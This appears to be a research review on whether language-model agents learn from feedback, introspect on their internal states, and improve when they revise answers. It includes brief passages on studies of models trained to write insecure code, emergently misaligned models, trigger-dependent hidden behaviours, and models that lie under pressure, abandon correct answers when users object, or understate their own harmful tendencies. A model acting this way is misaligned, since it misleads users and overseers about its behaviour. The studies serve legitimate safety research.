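The value of detection depends on how fast the world changes. In a slowly changing environment, an agent can score well by reacting to errors, so a high total is little evidence that it has understood anything. Flips every two trials make a better test of meta-reflection because they remove nearly all the benefit of reacting.

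None of the 16 models found the two-trial pattern under any prompt, and all of them were still making errors in the late blocks. The first version of *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had tested 13 models with flips every three trials and scored them all 0. A model with that score failed to anticipate the flips but could still have earned rewards, since a win-stay, lose-switch strategy would have earned 41 out of 60.

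Li and colleagues conclude that the models "struggle to abstract global patterns from experience". That may be too broad. Most of these models could probably have continued the series left, left, right, right if asked directly. In the test, the series was spread over 40 exchanges and mixed with the model's own choices, and the models were told only that one arm gives a reward each time and that the goal is to collect as much as possible. Nothing suggested that there was a pattern, so the models may have lacked only the tendency to look for one. This is still a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because nobody will tell it that its failures follow a pattern.

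### Looking for patterns across attempts and tasks

If models do not look for patterns across their failures unprompted, a developer can build that step into the system, as Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) did at Amazon in *SAMULE*. They argue that Reflexion, a loop in which an agent writes a note after each failed attempt, produces notes that are too general to be useful on hard tasks. Their system learns to write better notes by studying failures at three levels.

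1. One attempt. The agent tries a training task several times. After each failure, a language model compares the attempt with a reference solution, works out what went wrong and writes a new plan.
2. Many attempts at one task. The model reads all the attempts together, names the kinds of error that recur, adds any new kinds to a running list, and labels the faulty steps in each attempt.
3. Many tasks. The model gathers the attempts that contain the same kind of error, whatever the task, and writes general advice on how to avoid it.

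The system merges the three results into one reflection for each attempt. Ge and colleagues then train a smaller model to write these reflections from the record of an attempt alone, because new tasks come without a reference solution. The smaller model writes all reflections after that.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the share of tasks solved was:

| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Meeting planning |
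|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 4.4% | 44.1% | 38.5% |
| Reflexion | 5.6% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| Fixed advice for each kind of error | 9.4% | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| Retroformer variant | 12.8% | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| SAMULE | 20.0% | 60.3% | 48.5% |

TravelPlanner is a set of requests for travel plans that must satisfy many constraints. The trip and meeting tasks come from another benchmark, NATURAL PLAN. Retroformer also trains a model to write the notes, but does so by rewarding notes that led to better attempts.

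The comparison with Reflexion is uneven, because SAMULE was trained on tasks with reference solutions. But Ge and colleagues also ran a version without references, which still solved 18.3% of the TravelPlanner requests. Their variant of Retroformer was also trained, and it did worse. The content of the reflections therefore seems to matter. The lessons drawn across tasks seem to account for part of SAMULE's advantage, since fixed advice of that kind already beat Reflexion on all three sets.

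More reference material did not always help. The score fell to 15.6% when the model saw the reference solution both while reviewing single attempts and while sorting errors into kinds. A travel request can have many good answers, and Ge and colleagues suggest that the model focused too narrowly on the one it was shown and missed real errors that the reference did not reveal.

In another check, they gave agents the reflections, had them retry, and counted how many of the identified errors disappeared. On TravelPlanner, these errors fell by 67%, compared with 13% using Reflexion's notes, which fits the idea that a better diagnosis helps an agent avoid later failures. However, these reflections were written with access to the reference solution, so some may have revealed parts of the answer.

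A version for conversations comes closer to the cycle that Li and colleagues describe. The agent predicts each user reply before seeing it, compares the prediction with the real reply, and reflects only if the two differ in a way that matters. In simulated customer service, this version completed 76.0% of retail cases and 55.3% of airline cases. Reflexion, adapted to the same setting, completed 69.8% and 48.5%, and an agent without reflection completed 64.9% and 46.4%.

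SAMULE finds patterns across many rounds, but only during training. Its list of error types does not change afterwards, so it could not add a new type if an agent started to fail in some new and regular way. An agent facing the meta-bandit would need to find the pattern during the game.

### Is it only in-context learning?

A sceptic can reply that all of this is in-context learning, which researchers knew about long before anyone called it reflection. Li and colleagues could agree and still call it reflection, because they define reflection as the process of predicting, registering the outcome and changing one's predictions, whatever the mechanism.

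The harder problem is that most of the tests do not require the whole process. A win-stay, lose-switch strategy does well on the reversal test without any belief about the odds or memory beyond the previous trial. In the 2-back test, the earlier letters are all in the prompt, so the model only has to look them up. Li and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their tests did not correspond strictly to particular functions, though the later version assigns one function to each test. A good score on the first six tests is therefore weak evidence for a learning cycle. No purely reactive strategy can do well on the meta-bandit, but every model tested on it so far has failed.

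The wording of the instructions matters too. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a card-sorting test to five models and 120 people, and told all of them that the rule could change, though not when or how. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all beat the human participants, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. The prompt in *Reflection-Bench* contains no such warning. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the shape sink arose partly because the models had no reason to expect a change. Even with the warning, the four models that beat the humans sometimes kept applying the old rule after it had changed. This accounted for most of their few errors, but only a minority of the humans' errors.

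### Bare models and full agents

*Reflection-Bench* tests language models without tools, stored notes or a harness, because Li and colleagues wanted to measure what the model itself contributes. The benchmark does not show whether a complete agent with all three would adapt better.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested this with an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. The agents had to schedule meetings and could use three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. The working group changed without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. Some branches of the experiment omitted the last changes for comparison. Tools from the wrong group returned only a failure message. To calculate the main score, Ye took the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a possible change, then multiplied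 these shares together.

An agent can score low on this measure and still complete its tasks. One that called all three groups on every turn would complete every task, but its share would be one third in each period and its score about 0.04 after three periods. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this. It averaged only 0.14, but it usually called the working group along with others and completed between 69% and 100% of its turns, depending on the sequence of changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a higher average, 0.25, but when the working group was one it had not needed before, it often left that group out and failed.

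Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure:

| Model | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The instruction describes the win-stay, lose-switch strategy. The two stronger models could follow it very well when told to, but they had not adopted it unprompted, even with a harness and a full record of their failures. A harness alone therefore does not make an agent adapt efficiently. But this experiment tests belief updating, not meta-reflection. Changes came 25 turns apart, so an agent that only reacted to them would lose little each time, and three changes in a session are too few to reveal a pattern.

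### Newer models

The models in *Reflection-Bench* date from 2024, and the shape sink it reported is no longer a fair description of the best models, at least in text. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave card sorting and two other tests to ten more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The sorting rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and a model scored higher the fewer guesses it needed to make those five matches. When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants. More models reached that range on card sorting than on either of the other tests.

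Weaker models still had trouble when they saw the cards as images. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had excluded. Automatic notes that restated the current guess and the latest feedback seemed to help on the harder image version, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Haznitrama and colleagues did not include a meta-bandit. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published meta-bandit results for models newer than those in the original study, and Li and colleagues list none on the benchmark's project page. The finding that every model failed the test therefore applies only to the models of 2024. Models that reason at length before each choice might well notice that the reward moves every two trials, and an agent that can run code could search its own log for regular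 intervals.

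## The view that models can observe their own internal states

An agent can go through the whole learning cycle using only the record of its actions and their results, and an outsider with the same record could draw the same lessons. On the most ambitious view of self-reflection, a model can sometimes also introspect, which means reporting on its own activations and so giving its user information that the record does not contain.

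For the agent that wrote "I overlooked the price" after buying the $24 charger, such a report could show whether the price had no influence or the high rating outweighed it. The log cannot show which happened, and a developer would want to know because a clearer page would address the first fault, while a firmer instruction about the budget would address the second.

Nothing in the design of a language model rules out its reporting on its own internal states. When a model writes about its last answer, it can still draw on activations it computed over the earlier text, whereas an outside reader has only the words. However, agent harnesses often paste the log of a failed attempt into a new prompt. The model then computes new activations, which may not match those that produced the original choice.

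### Why fluent self-description proves little

Models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of how they think, so a model can write a convincing account of its own thinking without any introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and reported that it had "read the poem aloud several times". It had no voice and did not write hidden drafts. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the model was imitating human self-description.

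People's accounts of themselves can also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why anyone would act that way. Giving a plausible account of one's reasons that isn't based on the actual reasons is called confabulation.

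An onlooker has the same general theories as the person explaining, so if the person's explanation is no better than the onlooker's guess, there is little reason to think it came from looking inward. Most of the experiments on language models make this comparison. But someone who confabulates about some things can still have real self-knowledge about others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel directly but others have to infer from their faces, words or bodies.

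### A causal link between state and report

Comșa and Shanahan propose an undemanding standard. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process leads from that state or mechanism to the report. They point out that some philosophers explain human self-knowledge in a similar way, arguing that people come to know themselves by applying the methods they use to understand others.

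Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had none. They then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high".

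The model's report of its temperature meets the causal standard because the temperature affected the sentence and the model inferred the temperature from that sentence. Comșa and Shanahan offered this as an illustration and did not measure how often such reports are correct.

### Privileged access

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they have only read an instrument that anyone else could read.

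One definition of introspection requires privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outsider lacks. Under this definition, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because anyone who has a model's weights can, with enough effort, inspect everything it computes.

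They repeated the test with two GPT models and two Gemini models at 21 temperature settings. They varied the subject (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game) and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

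The models also judged the temperature used to generate sentences that other models had written. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own temperature than on another model's. On these prompts, the reports therefore fail even the weaker standard, which requires accuracy. A model might do better with neutral prompts, where temperature affects style more, but an outsider could then infer the temperature from the same clues.

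### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out the most detailed standard. A model's description of an internal state has to satisfy four criteria:

1. Accuracy. The description is true.
2. Grounding. It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality. The influence runs inside the network and does not pass through text the model has already written.
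4. Metacognitive representation. The network registers that it is in the state, and the report draws on this. The state does not simply turn into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines a researcher who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about" and then adds "love" because the stimulation has made that word likely. The answer is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognise its state before it produced the word.

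The three standards give different verdicts on simple cases:

| Case | Causal link | Privileged access | Lindsey's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model calls itself a neural network because it learned this in training | Fails | Fails | Fails grounding |
| A model correctly infers its temperature from its own sentence | Meets | Fails | Fails internality |
| Stimulation makes "love" the likeliest next word | Meets | Probably meets | Fails metacognitive representation |
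| The network registers a thought about love, then reports it | Meets | Meets | Meets all four |

Lindsey tested models by concept injection, adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Lindsey acknowledges that these tests give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. Most other researchers have looked for introspection in behaviour alone, by checking whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider can.

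### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind. They asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the models had not yet answered. They also asked whether the answer would be an even number, or would favour the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the original prompts separately to see how the models actually answered.

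Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This gain could have come from learning patterns in the examples, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the examples were all that mattered, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted it with 31.8%. More training data did not close this gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

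The trained models' predictions also reflected how likely their various answers were. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction gives "a" a 70% chance of being the second letter. On a test of this kind, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training. The outsider's average gap was 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so Llama could not have copied these probabilities from them.

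Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a main character in their story or the length of a response. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in to a user's hints or doubts, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, reached 76.5%. Self-prediction training also brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

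Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model may compute "Fuji" as its likely continuation and then identify its second letter, "u", before writing anything. This would explain why the models fail on long responses, which a model cannot work out in full before writing the first word.

These results are good evidence of privileged access, and the models met Lindsey's internality criterion because they wrote nothing before answering. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed also supports grounding. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model could simulate its answer without representing anything about its own states. A person asked for the second letter of the animal they would name might think "bat" and say "a" without knowing why a bat came to mind. Likewise, a model that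 can predict which charger it would pick may be unable to identify the reason.

### The problem of similar models

A model may predict its own behavior better than an outsider does merely because similar systems behave alike, without observing its own internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model's predictions about itself should be compared with a nearly identical model's predictions about it.

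They studied 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. One experiment used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical. They calculated each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences:

Direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

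They also asked the models which sentence was better, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and measured the preference in their answers. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

A model's answers and its probabilities both usually picked out the grammatical sentence, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25. The answers matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result for Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The models could express some knowledge of grammar, but these experiments found no privileged access to the probabilities they used when writing.

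This contradicts Binder and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before being trained to do so, and Song, Mahowald and Hu tested only models without that training. The objection about similarity applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which are very different models. It applies less to the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour, because the old and new versions were very similar and the predictions fitted the new version better. The added training data may have given some clues to the new answers, though.

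In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report that models without special training did better, on average, at tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The models had to predict a particular word of their next reply and their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, work out which version of a question had led to a reply, and guess a secret word from clues. However, the study did not compare nearly identical models, and a model can do better on some of the tasks if it is similar to the model that produced the behaviour. For example, the associations that lead a model from a secret word to a clue can also lead it from the clue back to the word, without it observing its internal states.

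Another test is whether a model's explanations of its decisions help others to predict it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to decide cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the decisions that these 18 would make on similar cases. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and the explanations helped more than those written by outside models that had given the same answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The training improved these predictions even on prompts from a new source, but Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models used introspection to make them.

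### Describing a trained-in behaviour

Binder and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about themselves. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models only to behave in a particular way, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code. The models could sometimes describe this behaviour, although no training example had described it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, using open models and very small adjustments to a single layer. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the answers reflected the training. The rate was 100% for risky gambles and 85% for insecure code. For a game where the model had learned to steer another player into saying a secret word, the rate was 66% when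 the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

They then replaced the training with one fixed pattern of numbers added to the original model's activations, which reproduced nearly the whole effect. The pattern for risky gambles did little to make a model describe itself as a writer of insecure code, and vice versa, so there was no sign that the model had a general ability to observe itself.

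A simple explanation is that a push towards risk makes a model both choose the gamble and say "risk" when asked what it prefers. That answer would have a real internal cause and so meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard, but, like Lindsey's "love" example, it would fail the criterion of metacognitive representation.

Whether a model's report of whether it favours risk shows privileged access depends on what the outsider knows. Someone who saw the training examples could tell at once that the model favours risk or avoids it, though someone who saw only the question could not. The report therefore does not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes facts that a stronger model could derive from the training data.

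Later work supports a link between these reports and the model's current state, but also shows that the link is fragile. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training described themselves differently once further training corrected them, as the grounding criterion requires. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that models are less able to describe a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this ability as unreliable without training and presents a way to train models to report learned behaviours, but leaves open whether the result is introspection in the strict sense.

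### Describing ordinary tendencies

A developer usually wants to know about tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models could predict such tendencies in themselves. The tests covered nine sets of behaviour, including lying under pressure, discrimination and breaking rules while using tools. They used nine models, three both with and without reasoning. For example, they measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. Llama predicted that it would never do so.

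They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| Information given | Model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same question about AI agents in general |
| The model's past behaviour | 0.19 | 0.28, another model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same question about AI agents in general |

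The models predicted themselves better when they had more information, but they did no better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves fitted the target model even better, at 0.35. That figure is weaker evidence, because averaging many predictions removes some of their random error.

The word "you" did make the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they seem to have relied on a general theory, here one about how AI assistants behave. Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

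These self-reports fail the test of privileged access, and most are not accurate enough to meet any of the standards. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that Binder and colleagues' models did better because a network processing a single prompt computes its likely answer, which it can then report. A tendency across hundreds of situations may not be represented in any single computation. Narrow training can be an exception, because it may create a constant bias towards risk that is present in the activations whatever the prompt. By this reasoning, an agent could perhaps report that it was about to choose the top-rated charger, but it would have to read its purchase history to find out that it tends to overspend.

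## How improvement over repeated attempts is measured

A record of an agent's results can be used to measure whether it does better on the next attempt, regardless of what the agent reports about itself. The right measure depends on the procedure. A model that revises an answer can make it worse, so the measure has to include losses as well as gains. An agent that restarts a task after each failure usually stops at its first success, so the number of tasks it has solved can't fall with more attempts. This makes it hard to separate learning from the benefit of having more chances.

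### Four ways an answer can change

The usual measure of revision is the change in accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right afterwards minus the share that were right before. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, follows each answer individually. An answer can stay right, go from right to wrong, go from wrong to right, or stay wrong. These four counts give two rates:

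harm rate h = answers that went from right to wrong / answers that were right at first

recovery rate r = answers that went from wrong to right / answers that were wrong at first

If a is the accuracy before revision, the change in accuracy is:

Δ = (1 − a)r − ah

Two of Zhang's results show how much the change in accuracy can leave out. One model answered school mathematics problems, the other answered yes/no questions about a passage, and both revised their own answers without outside feedback.

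| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |

The models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers to begin with that it still gained 25.5 points. A developer who saw only the gain might turn on revision for easier questions, where it could make many right answers wrong.

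A change close to zero is just as ambiguous. On the same mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, because the procedure kept the original answer in nearly every case. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but revision had corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong.

Many studies report only accuracy before and after revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out what can be inferred from those two figures, using a result from Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round of revision. GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected between 0 and 9 wrong ones. Since only nine answers were wrong to begin with, its recovery rate, the share of wrong answers it corrected, could have been anything from 0%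 to 100%. With oracle labels, which protect right answers from being changed, the total rose to 195, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four of the nine.

"Recovery" also has more than one meaning. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines it as a share of all questions, including those the model had already answered correctly. By that definition, the larger Llama model's recovery rate would be 3.7%, not 35.0%.

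Even with the same definition, recovery rates are hard to compare between models because each model is correcting a different set of wrong answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that a stronger model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it does make are harder to fix. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect harder errors as much as poor self-correction.

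The rule for deciding which answer counts can also affect the score. Zhang told some models to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and the program kept the first answer if it could not find a valid change. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% after revision under this rule, but 0.0% when Zhang scored the revised text directly. Zhang attributes the 0.0% to answer format and does not treat it as evidence about the model's reasoning.

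### The same rates at different starting points

A model that revises equally well can gain or lose accuracy, depending on how many of its answers were right at first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and revision makes 3% of its right answers wrong (the harm rate) and corrects 20% of its wrong answers (the recovery rate). If 900 answers are right at first, revision spoils 27 and corrects 20, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.3%. If only 600 are right at first, revision spoils 18 and corrects 80, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.2%.

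Revision helps only if

r / h > a / (1 − a)

Reitich calculates that at 75% initial accuracy, revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than 3 times the harm rate. At 95%, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate, so if the harm rate is above about 5.3%, even correcting every wrong answer would not raise accuracy. A method can therefore raise accuracy on a hard benchmark and lower it on an easy one, even if its recovery and harm rates are the same on both.

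On *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233 across five models. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

The two rates can change with the mix of questions. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's solution. Reitich measured the rates on one set of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a new set. The average error was 0.8 points when the new set had the same mix of simple and complex problems, but 7.1 points when all its problems were of one complexity level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points. A harm rate measured on one benchmark may therefore not hold on another, even for the same model and prompt.

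### Revising again and again

If the model revises its answers repeatedly, the same calculation applies to each round. Right answers survive with probability 1 − h, and wrong ones become right with probability r, so the accuracy after a round is:

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy stops changing when a′ = a, which happens when the model ruins as many answers as it repairs, or ah = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives the fixed point:

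a* = r / (r + h)

In the example this is 0.20 / 0.23, or about 87%. To see how fast accuracy gets there, rewrite the rule as a′ = (1 − h − r)a + r. The fixed point satisfies a* = (1 − h − r)a* + r, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

a′ − a* = (1 − h − r)(a − a*)

Each round therefore shrinks the distance from the fixed point by the same factor, here 0.77. After t rounds, starting from an accuracy of a₀:

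aₜ = a* + (1 − h − r)ᵗ(a₀ − a*)

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 66.2% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 71.0% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 74.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 79.7% | 87.8% |
| Limit | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Once accuracy reaches its limit, the model still changes right answers to wrong ones on 2.6% of the questions in every round and corrects the same number of wrong answers. Accuracy stays steady, but whether a user gets a right answer can depend on the round in which the program stops.

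Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published the same model in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "confidence level" is 1 − h and their "critique score" is r. They tested the model with eight language models on eight benchmarks. They estimated the two rates from a single revision, then used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves fitted well, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers with accuracy set at levels from 0% to 100%, and every run converged on the same final accuracy.

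The formula also explains why oracle labels are so flattering. If a program stops revising each answer as soon as it is right, the harm rate is zero, and the formula becomes:

aₜ = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ(1 − a₀)

This accuracy rises towards 100% for any recovery rate above zero. In the example, ten rounds would raise it from 60% to 95.7%, above the 87% the same model could reach by itself. Yang and colleagues confirmed the effect in experiments where they froze each answer once it was right.

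### When the rates do not stay constant

All of this assumes that the harm and recovery rates are the same in every round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B. Their procedure favours this result because they repeated the question with only the latest answer in the prompt, so a given answer to a given question had the same chance of changing in any round. There is less reason to expect constant rates in a procedure like Self-Refine, where the prompt grows each round.

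The average rates can also change between rounds even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers. It has a 40% chance per round of repairing each of 50 of them, and can never repair the other 50. If we ignore harm, it repairs 20 in the first round, a recovery rate of 20%. Of the 80 left, only 30 are repairable, so it repairs 12 in the second round, or 15%. In the third round the rate is about 11%. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic, because repairable answers make up a smaller share of the wrong answers left after each round.

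Some published curves can't come from constant rates. If h and r are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy moves towards the fixed point without changing direction. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models wrote free-form answers, early gains were often followed by a plateau or a decline. A lasting decline after a rise means that at least one of the rates has changed. In *MatSciBench*, 56.1% of the answers that stayed wrong were repeats of the previous answer, which also suggests that another round often isn't a new chance to correct the mistake.

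Combining the rates for different kinds of revision also assumes that a right answer is equally likely to stay right in the next step, however it was produced. Reitich tested this with a chain in which one model solved a problem again using another's solution, and a third model then checked the result. The rates calculated by combining the two steps were usually close to those measured across the whole chain, but they differed by 13 points in one group of problems.

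### Measures for agents that start again

Other measures are needed for agents that retry whole tasks. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines several, based on the number of the attempt on which the agent first solves each task. If the agent fails a task on all T allowed attempts, that number is set to T + 1.

For example, an agent might have up to four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves four on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third, and never solves the other three.

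| Measure | Definition | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within T attempts | Tasks solved by attempt T / all tasks | 7/10 = 70% | How many tasks needed no second attempt |
| Recovery after a failed first attempt | Tasks solved on attempts 2 to T / tasks failed on attempt 1 | 3/6 = 50% | How hard those failed tasks were |
| Average attempt of first success | Mean of the first successful attempt, with unsolved tasks counted as T + 1 | 26/10 = 2.6 | Whether the agent became faster or solved more tasks |
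| Area under the success curve | Mean of the success rates within 1, 2, …, T attempts | (40 + 60 + 70 + 70)/4 = 60% | Whether the gains came early or lasted |
| Recovery at attempt t | Tasks first solved on attempt t / tasks still unsolved before it | 2/6 = 33% on attempt 2 | That the tasks left over get harder |

The third and fourth measures contain the same information, because the average attempt of first success always equals T + 1 − T × area. In the example, this is 5 − 4 × 0.6 = 2.6. Improvements in both should therefore be counted as one result. The name of the third measure is also misleading, since an agent can lower its average without solving any task sooner. In one comparison by Bai and colleagues, the average fell by 0.65 attempts, and 0.64 of that came from changes in which tasks the agent solved at all.

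The area under a curve can also summarise progress that isn't measured as success or failure. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) adds up the total number of discoveries an agent has made after each round of a game, so earlier discoveries count more. Yu and Tian found that this kind of progress did not rise in step with what the agent knew or could support with evidence.

### Why a rising success curve needs a baseline

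Once an agent has solved a task, the task counts as solved for every later attempt. The curve of success within 1, 2, 3 or more attempts can therefore rise or stay level but never fall, even if the agent is getting worse. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving any task on any attempt, and keeps no memory of its failures. The chance that it fails six times in a row is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so it solves 88% of tasks within six attempts:

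| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 83% | 88% |

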